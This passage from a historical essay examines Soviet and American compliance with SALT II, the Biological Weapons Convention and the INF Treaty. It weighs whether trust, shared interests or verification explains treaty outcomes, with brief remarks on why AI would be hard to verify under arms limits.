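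The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space. Katayev (1986), an internal note by a Soviet arms control official, admitted that its orientation contradicted the ABM Treaty and that it was meant to cover the north-east, from which missiles might come. Moscow kept to its public explanation, let American visitors tour the site in 1987, and offered in 1988 to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the treaty for nine or ten more years. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

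American officials feared that the radar would direct a nationwide missile defence. Such a defence would also have needed large numbers of interceptors, and the Soviet Union never brought the radar into service. One administration specialist thought the Soviets could have built it legally on the border at somewhat higher cost. If so, they broke the treaty to save money, which raises doubts about how seriously they took it. When the satellite found the radar, American analysts expected it to start working in 1987, so Washington had about four years to respond. Taking several years to detect the violation was tolerable because it needed even longer to become useful.

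### Whether cheating paid

Critics concluded from this record that the United States, the more honest side, lost out by obeying its agreements while the Soviet Union obeyed only the parts it liked. Trachtenberg still makes this argument.

The critics were right about enforcement. Washington accused Moscow in public but did little else, and by early 1985 the Pentagon had not asked for extra money to offset the violations. The responses proposed in 1986 were weak. The Pentagon suggested keeping two ageing submarines and replacing 50 old missiles with ones carrying MIRVs, for a net gain of 100 warheads. Whitehead pointed out that the United States already had 7,000, and Reagan asked why anyone would keep submarines that were nearly worn out.

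But the responses were weak largely because the violations had changed so little. Adelman, who wanted to abandon SALT II, acknowledged in 1985 that "Our security has not yet suffered because of Soviet noncompliance." If the most prominent accusers could not point to any harm, it is hard to argue that cheating decided who gained from the treaty. The better criticism of SALT II is that it allowed too much. Soviet ballistic missile warheads rose to over 9,000 by 1986, and most of that growth was legal. Reagan's statement in May 1986 gave the 1979 total as about 7,000. *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report* (Reagan, 1986), sent three weeks later, gave it as about 5,000.

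Defenders of the limits replied that a build-up without them would have been worse. The CIA told Congress in June 1985 that the Soviet Union could have as many as 21,000 warheads by the mid-1990s if it chose to expand. The CBO calculated that matching such a force would take, for example, 867 more MX missiles, at about $27 billion, or 36 more Trident submarines, at about $94 billion excluding bases and crews.

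These figures point to an expensive race more than a mortal danger. The CBO also estimated that, with some warning, about 9,300 American warheads would survive a Soviet attack in 1996 if the limits continued. Without the limits, and with a large Soviet build-up, about 9,800 would survive, because the United States would keep older submarines and arm more bombers. Land-based missiles would do much worse without the limits. About half of a planned force of small mobile missiles would survive if the limits continued, but less than 15 percent would survive if the Soviets expanded as far as the CIA thought they could.

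The main weakness in the defenders' argument is that no one can show that undetected violations were marginal. The Soviet Union was running a huge secret germ-weapons programme in these years, in breach of another treaty. Hiding a militarily significant number of missile silos would have been far harder, so SALT II was better protected against large secret violations.

### Whether the treaty restrained anyone

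Neither government trusted the other, and the treaty was not legally in force, so the simplest explanation for their compliance is that the limits did little to constrain them. In *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Kelley told the Secretary of Defense in 1985 that the Joint Chiefs expected continued restraint to have little effect on American modernisation for two to three years. Casey said of the Soviets that "right now they already have all that they need".

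The National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Strategic Forces in the 1990s in a No-SALT Environment* (1986) projected that the Soviet Union would have about 12,000 warheads in 1990 with the limits and 12,000 to 14,000 without them. By 1996 the limits would allow 14,000 to 15,000, while a deliberate effort to exceed them could produce 16,000 to 20,000. The council thought Moscow might not make that effort, because it would be expensive and, if very large, would disrupt Gorbachev's plans to modernise industry. This conclusion suited an administration that had just decided to drop the limits, but the CIA had told Congress much the same thing a year earlier.

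Yet the limits do seem to have changed which weapons each side kept, and a little of how many, without changing the general size of either force. By 1986 Soviet forces had grown to within a few launchers of both the 820 and the 1,200 ceilings and stopped there. A country following only its own military plans would have had no reason to stop at those numbers. The intelligence council also expected that without the limits the Soviets would keep some older missiles they would otherwise scrap, and put several warheads on missiles like the SS-25. Once the limits were gone, the American administration decided to overhaul Poseidon submarines and keep them in service until the mid to late 1990s.

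Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan in 1985 that abandoning restraint would be a great error, because Soviet missile production lines were already open and the Soviets could expand faster. Senator John Chafee argued similarly when the 131st bomber flew, saying the administration had given Moscow an excuse to resume an arms race that Moscow could win in the short run. The limits probably appealed to Moscow for economic reasons. Both governments could therefore prefer the limits to a race even though they thought very badly of each other.

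The seven years were also an easy test. By American estimates, the ceilings would have begun to obstruct both sides' plans in about 1987 or 1988, and the United States stopped observing them at the end of 1986. The cut to 2,250, which would have hurt Moscow most, never took effect. Without ratification, the two governments observed only the limits that roughly fitted their plans.

Later events suggest that Soviet plans mattered more than the treaty. According to figures it later declared for START, the Soviet Union had 2,500 launchers and heavy bombers in September 1990, almost exactly as many as in 1979. It had not used the American breach as an excuse to race. But by then Gorbachev was trying to cut military spending and negotiating deeper reductions, so we cannot tell from this number what Brezhnev would have built without SALT II.

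## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

The Soviet Union kept to most of the SALT II ceilings even though no treaty in force required it to, but in the same years it was breaking a treaty it had ratified, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, which use germs or natural poisons against people, animals or crops. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

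The Biological Weapons Convention counts against the view that rivals will keep an agreement as long as both recognise the disadvantages of having none. Both superpowers said they wanted a world without biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own, so the Soviet Union had no arms race to lose, and it would have saved a great deal of money by keeping the treaty. Although rivals' shared interests are seldom this clear, the Soviet Union violated the treaty.

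### A weapon Washington did not want

Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". American officials had also concluded that the weapons had little military use, and the country could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power had another reason to stop, because germ weapons are comparatively cheap and American research might have shown poorer countries how to make them. According to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, the biologist Matthew Meselson played a key role in persuading Nixon and Kissinger.

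Britain had also given up its programme and in 1969 proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Other historians dispute that the draft provided for inspections, but the final text contains no such provision. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

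Washington gave up almost nothing by signing, because it was already destroying its stocks. American experts expected the Soviets to gain little from cheating, since the weapons were so poor. Washington seemed to have no reason to fight for inspections, which Moscow had refused in the test ban talks and which would have brought Soviet inspectors into American laboratories. Moscow gave up even less, since it would lose weapons that its rival no longer had, or nothing at all if it meant to break the treaty.

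### Fifty sites and a cover story

The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of this work using the new methods of genetic engineering. Soviet leaders were therefore already acting in bad faith when they signed.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a similar figure, with nearly 50 sites under civilian cover and five run by the military. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of material within a year of receiving the order. Many of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

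Biopreparat's cover story for local people was that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 percent of the work. Its cover story for many employees was that they were developing defences against germ weapons, which the convention allows. At one institute with a staff of 4,200, only 30 people had clearance to know that the work was offensive, according to Leitenberg's slides (University of Maryland, 2013). One scientist in the programme scoffed at the idea that the rest had not guessed.

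The secret nearly came out in the spring of 1979, when between 66 and 300 people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet authorities seized the doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory, and the Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente. The convention gave the Americans no right to inspect the site. Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted about the outbreak, led a team to the city after the Soviet collapse and found that most of the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory on the same day.

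### What the defectors told

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The following spring the American and British governments privately asked Moscow to end it. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, took a draft denial to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew that "none of what is written here is true", but Moscow sent the denial anyway. Alibek defected in 1992, and his book *Biohazard* put the Soviet stockpile at hundreds of tons.

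Mikhail Gorbachev also lied about the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, senior American and British officials, including George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher, raised it with him or his foreign minister as many as 15 times. He repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. His concessions on other weapons, which Kydd treats as costly signals, were probably sincere, but they did not predict what he would do about germ weapons. Leitenberg's explanation is that Gorbachev was losing control of the country and that his military was deceiving him about parts of the programme.

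In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted, under American pressure, that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that the work had continued until March of that year. He ordered it to stop but never dismissed the generals who ran it. In September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military biological sites. Visits to other sites confirmed what the two governments already believed, but Russian negotiators insisted on settling rules and definitions before allowing visits to the military sites. They also demanded to see American military laboratories overseas. The talks ended in 1996 without access to the Russian military sites. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Vladimir Putin later withdrew Yeltsin's admission, and that Russia now says the Soviet work was purely defensive.

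### Why Moscow cheated

Soviet leaders may have thought the Americans were cheating too. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons. A memorandum to Gorbachev in 1990 made the same claim.

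The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this suspicion by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the United States had kept a secret programme after 1969. Other parts of the government discovered the operation and shut it down in 1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their view that the operation may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed.

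Leitenberg concluded two years later that the false reports had not affected the Soviet decision. He had interviewed former officials and senior scientists, and found no mention of the reports in Central Committee papers. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence about 1971, but the interviews are stronger evidence. Soviet intelligence also never found a site where the supposed American work was going on. Zilinskas, who takes Soviet distrust seriously, thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had stopped.

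Distrust of Washington probably helped the programme's supporters defend it more than it persuaded the programme's leaders. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge, could say that Washington had moved the work to universities and private companies, and his critics had no way to disprove it. Nixon's gesture was also a weak signal in Kydd's sense. He had given up a weapon that his government considered almost useless, so an untrustworthy government might have done the same.

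There is better evidence that Moscow valued the weapons more highly, though it is clearer for a few individuals than for the Soviet state. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetics. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists agreed that he was the most influential advocate of the weapons programme. Brezhnev took little interest in military details and left such decisions to the Defence Ministry.

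Soviet generals were divided over the value of germ weapons. In the late 1960s, some officers thought that these weapons solved no military problem and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff came to see a use for germ weapons against the survivors of a nuclear war, or against China's much larger population. This is an educated guess, because none of the scientists he interviewed had clearance to see war plans. The delivery systems the Soviets built could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg still finds the purpose of the weapons unclear, and raises the possibility that the programme had run out of control.

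Secrecy made the programme easier to start and to protect. Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping it secret among the six factors behind the decision, along with a large civilian industry that could provide cover. But a weapon nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, so the programme would have been worth having only if Moscow expected to use the weapons, or if its supporters wanted the laboratories and budgets for their own sake.

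The Politburo's behaviour in the 1980s is further evidence that detection mattered. In November 1986 it began discussing when to destroy the stockpiles, because negotiations on chemical weapons seemed likely to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet factories. The prospect of inspection had achieved more than the Soviet Union's signed promises had in 14 years, although the military and Biopreparat won repeated delays and the research continued.

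### The payoff that Washington got wrong

American policy rested on the assumption that the Soviet Union would prefer mutual restraint to being the only country with germ weapons (R > T in the notation of the two games). The United States had that preference because it thought the weapons nearly worthless, and American officials assumed that their rivals did too. They may have been right about the weapons, since nobody has shown that the programme ever gave Moscow a military advantage, but they were wrong to think that Soviet decision-makers shared their opinion.

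With T higher than R, Soviet compliance depended on the risk of being caught and punished, which was small. Suppose each period in the prisoner's dilemma is a year, with R = 3, T = 5 and a discount factor of 0.9. Pasechnik defected about 17 years after the convention was signed. If discovery takes that long, complying is better than cheating only if the cheater expects a payoff of about −7 a year or lower afterwards, which is worse than the −5 used for a ruinous race.

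A country that violated SALT had to worry that the other side would build more missiles. The Soviet Union faced no similar risk when it violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had given up biological weapons unconditionally and had no plans to make more, so exposure would not have restarted an arms race. When evidence of the Soviet violations came in 1990, the American and British governments wanted to settle the matter quietly, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev.

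Those who think shared interests are enough can fairly reply that the Soviet leadership never thought a world without the treaty would be worse, so the case does not test their theory. But this makes the theory much less useful to a government deciding whether to sign. Washington could not tell from Moscow's signature whether the Soviets honestly wanted the ban, so it needed evidence of what they were doing, or else had to trust them.

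### Why silos are easier to limit than laboratories

SALT I, signed a few weeks later, also had no inspectors, yet each side could watch the other carry it out. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) traces this kind of difference to two features of technology that has both military and civilian uses. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

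Low distinguishability means that an agreement needs more monitoring. High integration worsens the transparency–security trade-off, because the same technology is in many other weapons and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe apply the two variables to 24 technologies and expect four kinds of outcome:

| | Few military and civilian uses | Many military or civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for a limit | Warships and aircraft: limits with no inspection or restricted inspection |
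| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspection | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons: a "dead zone" where talks usually fail |

When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for weapons and for space flight. The Americans therefore asked for inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known pads. Satellites had improved too, but Vaynman and Volpe stress that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. The missiles also had few uses outside nuclear war and space flight, so monitoring them revealed little about anything else.

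Biological weapons programmes are hard to detect because a plant that grows microbes for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons, and because drug companies, farms and hospitals all depend on the same science. Suppose a country has 5,000 biological laboratories and factories, 50 of them belonging to a secret weapons programme, and inspectors visit 100 a year at random. They have a 64 percent chance of entering at least one weapons site. But if inspectors recognise a weapons site only one time in ten, the chance of exposing the programme in a given year falls to about 10 percent. About 99 of the 100 visits would be to legitimate sites, each with its own secrets to protect.

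Vaynman and Volpe predict that limits on technologies in the dead zone will fail. States did sign the convention, but Vaynman and Volpe still count it as support for their theory because the lack of verification left it badly flawed. That makes the theory rather hard to refute. It explains why the convention has no inspectors better than it explains why states signed. Signing required little of them, which explains their decision well enough.

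Vaynman and Volpe's treatment of chemical weapons raises another doubt. They note that armies kept both chemical and biological weapons in specialised units, while the related civilian industries spread throughout the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as niche and modern biotechnology as ubiquitous. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors, although chemical companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. A widespread civilian industry therefore does not always rule out inspection. The biological convention may lack inspectors because biological work is harder to recognise, or because governments wanted verification less in 1972 than in 1993. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology decides everything, and they expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well.

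### The inspection protocol of 2001

The parties tried to strengthen the convention after the Soviet programme became known. Government experts studied possible verification measures from 1991 to 1994, and negotiators began work on a legally binding protocol in 1995. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, the protocol would have created an international organisation whose inspectors would regularly visit declared facilities and could investigate suspicious ones. By early 2001 the parties still disagreed widely over export controls and how much the inspectors could see.

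That summer the United States rejected the draft and withdrew its support for the whole effort. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, said that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same two problems. Leitenberg, by contrast, blames the United States for destroying the chance of verification.

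Mahley had a point about routine visits, because Biopreparat had spent years preparing stories for visitors, and Soviet officials lied to the first Western inspectors in 1991. But inspectors guided by Pasechnik's account did confirm the programme. The power to investigate a particular site would have been more useful than regular tours of declared sites. Under a protocol that granted this power, the United States could have asked to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979, and a refusal would have been informative.

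The convention had 189 parties in March 2026, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* article, but still no inspectorate. A working group that the parties set up in 2022 has been discussing compliance and verification in a bad political climate. Shortly after invading Ukraine that year, Russia accused the United States before the Security Council of military activity in Ukrainian biological laboratories. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* says the resulting fight over compliance is at a "precarious point". The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* criticizes the convention as bad at confirming or refuting allegations and calls for more openness from the leading powers.

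Moscow has made such accusations since 1949, and Soviet documents from 1953 show that it knew its charges of American germ warfare in Korea were false. Inspections could help other countries judge an accusation, but they would not stop a government from repeating one it knows is false.

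## The INF Treaty, 1987: did trust between leaders matter?

Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Gorbachev agreed to open Soviet missile bases to American inspectors and to let them live beside a Soviet missile factory, while Soviet scientists were still developing germ weapons in secret. The treaty is the best case for the view that arms control needs trust, because the two leaders had grown to like each other and Moscow accepted terms it had refused for years.

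The dispute began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union started deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach almost all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided both to station new American missiles in Europe and to offer talks. Two years later Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles, an idea known as the zero option. Perkovich thinks Richard Perle persuaded Reagan to propose it partly because a hawkish administration had to look interested in arms control to get Congress to fund weapons. Moscow refused and walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived in late 1983.

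### Unequal cuts

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Both sides had three years to destroy them and their launchers, and could never build more. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. Each side could also take the nuclear warheads off its missiles and keep them. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) gives the numbers destroyed:

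| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles (1,000–5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range missiles (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) lists 654 SS-20s among the Soviet missiles. Each SS-20 could carry three warheads and each of the other missiles one, so the Soviet missiles could have carried about 3,150 warheads, almost four times as many as the American ones.

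### Inspectors at the factory gate

Because the missiles were mobile, the treaty relied on inspectors far more than SALT had. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes the process. Before the signing, each government listed its missiles, launchers and sites, including 133 Soviet sites in three countries and 34 American sites in six. Inspectors made baseline visits in July and August 1988 to check the lists. They then watched the other side burn, crush, blow up or cut up its missiles, and visited the old bases to confirm that they had closed.

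Short-notice visits made it risky to bring missiles back. Each side could make 20 visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival in the country but did not have to name the site until after they landed. The host then had an hour to stop missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Inspectors could search any building or vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, but only their escorts could take photographs. They reported only what they had seen, and governments decided whether the other side was complying.

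The treaty also let each side permanently monitor one of the other's plants. American inspectors watched the gates at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. Votkinsk had made SS-20s and was still making the SS-25, the intercontinental missile at the centre of the SALT II dispute. The Moscow Times (2012) explained that the SS-25 was similar to the SS-20 but slightly larger, so inspectors had to check that nobody was hiding a banned SS-20 inside an SS-25.

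The same problem arose at the bases, because the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for SS-25s, which travelled in sealed canisters. The negotiators solved it by counting warheads. An SS-25 carried one and an SS-20 carried three, and the plutonium in a warhead constantly gives off neutrons that pass through the canister wall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out the procedure:

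1. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base of each kind and measured the neutrons coming from the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks.
2. At a converted base, inspectors measured each canister from the outside while their escorts watched. Both sides recorded the results.
3. If a reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted.
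4. If the difference was larger, the Soviets had to open the canister.
5. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

If three warheads emit three times as many neutrons as one, an SS-20 would have exceeded the SS-25 benchmark by 200 percent, so even a crude measurement was enough to tell them apart. Its crudeness also helped protect secrets, because the detector could show how many warheads a missile carried without revealing how they worked. This eased the trade-off between transparency and security where both sides had most to hide. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat the test as a model of verification and note that AI has no equivalent.

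### Washington asks for less

In March 1987 the United States proposed much more intrusive inspections, including "challenge" visits to suspected sites at short notice. Some American hard-liners liked the plan because they expected Moscow to reject it. But the Soviets accepted the principle and began pressing for access to places that Western governments wanted to keep closed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy then demanded a ban on challenge visits wherever inspectors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany also objected to visits near their own sensitive bases. A Pentagon official told Time that the thought of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

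That August the administration proposed fewer inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported its public explanation that Gorbachev had just agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, and a total ban is easier to police than a limit of 100 warheads on each side. That was true, but it does not explain why the agencies wanted certain places kept off limits. The August plan also dropped the permanent monitoring of factories because it assumed missile plants would close. But Votkinsk was going to stay open to make SS-25s, and the final treaty restored the monitoring.

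By December the two sides had switched their usual positions on inspections. In talks on long-range weapons, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, offered inspections to count the bombs on each bomber. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, replied, "We cannot agree to that." Coe and Vaynman's trade-off evidently applied to an open society as well as a closed one when it faced the prospect of actual inspections.

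### The case for trust

Soviet leaders had resisted inspectors on their territory since the 1940s. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, argue that Gorbachev let them in because he had come to trust Reagan. They define trust as accepting vulnerability in the expectation that the other side will not exploit it. On their account, verification cannot simply replace trust, because a government that admits inspectors has to believe that the other side won't use the access against it.

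Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, where they promised not to seek military superiority. The next spring Gorbachev told his negotiator at a European security conference in Stockholm to accept on-site inspections of conventional forces. The General Staff, the Defence Ministry and the KGB opposed this, and Akhromeyev accused the negotiator of "state treason". In October 1986, at Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. They failed because Reagan would not accept limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned defence against missiles. Gorbachev nevertheless went home saying that he could work with Reagan. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in private as he had before.

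Gorbachev then made three large concessions in 1987. In February he stopped making an INF treaty conditional on limits to SDI. In June he agreed to inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and in July he accepted a worldwide ban on both classes of missile. Washington gave little in return, but it did not take advantage of him either. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, later said that the administration had deliberately avoided gloating over Soviet concessions. Wheeler and colleagues think this restraint made Gorbachev more willing to take the next risk.

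Kydd focuses on American trust in Moscow. He interprets Soviet concessions, such as accepting unequal cuts and dropping the link to missile defence, as costly signals that could raise that trust towards the level needed for cooperation.

It is doubtful that these signals required the Soviet Union to give up much. It kept thousands of long-range warheads, many of which could hit the same European targets as an SS-20. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviet military mostly supported the treaty because it removed the American missiles they feared most. By early 1987 Soviet scientists had also helped convince Gorbachev that SDI was not much of a threat, so dropping the link gave away less than it seemed to. A hostile but sensible government might have made the same concessions.

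The concession on the Oka missile was more painful. The Soviets had tested the new missile to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's limit, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted on including it. Gorbachev agreed in April 1987, at a meeting that Akhromeyev was allowed to join only after the subject had changed. The Soviet Union eventually had to destroy 239 Okas, and Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". However, the concession was less generous than it looked in Washington. Savranskaya and Blanton found a Soviet document from that October which gave a modified Oka a range of up to 600 kilometres and suggested not telling the Americans.

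The signals still had not persuaded everyone when the treaty was signed. In August Reagan was still accusing Moscow of massacring civilians in Afghanistan. In November Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, predicted that Gorbachev's reforms were only a "breathing space" before the Soviet Union expanded its power again. Reagan was more hopeful than Gates. A poll in December found that 65 percent of Americans had a favourable impression of Gorbachev, though people can like a foreign leader without expecting him to keep a treaty that nobody monitors.

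### The Pershings and the Soviet economy

Others explain the treaty by Soviet fear of the Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The missiles could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and Soviet leaders believed they could destroy the command centres in Moscow without warning. Gorbachev called them "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists doubted that the missile had the range or accuracy for such an attack, but Soviet leaders did not believe them. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) credits this fear with making the treaty possible, and ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), based on interviews with American diplomats, says that Gorbachev preferred zero missiles on both sides to facing the Pershings. He also thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy.

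The American decision to sign is easier to explain than the Soviet one. The treaty removed a threat to NATO and cut Soviet forces much more than American ones, so Reagan had good reason to want it whatever he thought of Gorbachev.

The Pershing missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet Union responded by refusing to negotiate for more than a year. The missiles were just as dangerous to Gorbachev's two predecessors, who also faced a failing economy, so fear of having no agreement can't by itself explain why Moscow settled in 1987 and not in 1984. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness was necessary, but argue that Gorbachev's main rivals for the leadership in 1985 would probably have chosen confrontation, which is a reasonable guess.

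The timing also makes it harder to credit the treaty to the personal bond between Reagan and Gorbachev. In the spring of 1985, months before the Geneva summit, Akhromeyev's staff secretly began drafting a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. Its first stage would have removed the intermediate-range missiles from Europe, which suited the Soviet Union because it had large conventional forces. The drafters seem to have expected the Americans to refuse. Gorbachev then accepted inspectors at Stockholm when he had met Reagan only once and was disappointed with him. Wheeler and colleagues leave open whether he would have done so without the Geneva meeting.

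The documents from 1987 point more clearly to interest than to trust. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, wrote the memorandum that persuaded him to drop the link to SDI. Yakovlev argued that the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that Moscow needed a quick success if it wanted a treaty on long-range missiles before he left office. A bold offer would also soften the bad publicity from a Soviet nuclear test due the next day. None of this depended on Reagan being trustworthy. In April Gorbachev accused the Americans of "very real extortion" and gave way on the Oka at the same meeting. Two days later he told the Politburo that a treaty was in the Soviet interest.

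Gorbachev kept making concessions that his generals thought dangerous, which is easier to understand if he no longer expected an American attack. In January 1986 Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had recognised that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Someone who believes that has less to fear from inspectors, because the layout of a missile base is mainly useful to an attacker. But Gorbachev could believe it and still doubt that the United States would keep a treaty if it could cheat unnoticed. Chernyaev wrote the entry nine months before Reykjavik, so Gorbachev's later bond with Reagan cannot have caused the belief. The bond probably helped, especially by keeping Gorbachev negotiating when he was getting so little in return, but there is little evidence that the treaty depended on it.

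### What "trust, but verify" meant

At the signing Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "Trust, but verify", and said the treaty had the most stringent inspections in history. Wheeler and colleagues object that the proverb wrongly separates trust from verification, because Gorbachev needed some trust to accept the verification. But they agree that neither leader could have won over the sceptics in his own government without inspections.

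The Americans sought only as much verification as they would accept in return, and then had to decide what to do about what they could not verify. Nitze explained their reasoning a week after the signing, in a speech filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that only inspections anywhere and at any time offered any hope of finding every hidden missile, and that the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right. Under the treaty, American inspectors could not search undeclared sites. They could make 20 short-notice visits a year to the 133 declared Soviet sites, so if they chose at random, they had about a 15 percent chance of reaching any particular site in a given year.

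Nitze's argument to senators about the remainder was that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train crews to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing, and that the missiles would have little military value without tests, trained crews and bases. He was not asking senators to trust Moscow. His argument matched Krass's standard of catching the violations that matter. It did not satisfy everyone in the Pentagon. A newspaper report in the same file described a dispute over whether the Soviets had more SS-20s than the 650 they had declared. During the dispute, the Secretary of Defense reportedly asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate.

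The inspections went well. Each side used all 60 of its short-notice visits in the first three years. In December 1988, after about 150 inspections of all kinds, the American general in charge told a Latvian reporter that the Soviets were carrying out the treaty "irreproachably".

### How the treaty ended

The inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, but the ban had no expiry date, so each side then had to rely on its national technical means to check the other's compliance. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. By 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile. Russia replied that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles.

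Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, described the alleged deception in 2018. He said Russia had first tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and then over short distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal on its own, but together they revealed a banned weapon. The old inspections might not have caught this even if they had continued, because they covered sites the two governments had listed for the missiles of the 1980s.

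Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because it thought the military balance had turned against it since Gorbachev signed. Several of its neighbours, including China, had meanwhile built missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. Many American strategists also resented a ban that did not bind China. Both governments therefore had less to lose from the treaty's collapse than in 1987. They also trusted each other less, so the collapse does not show which change mattered more.

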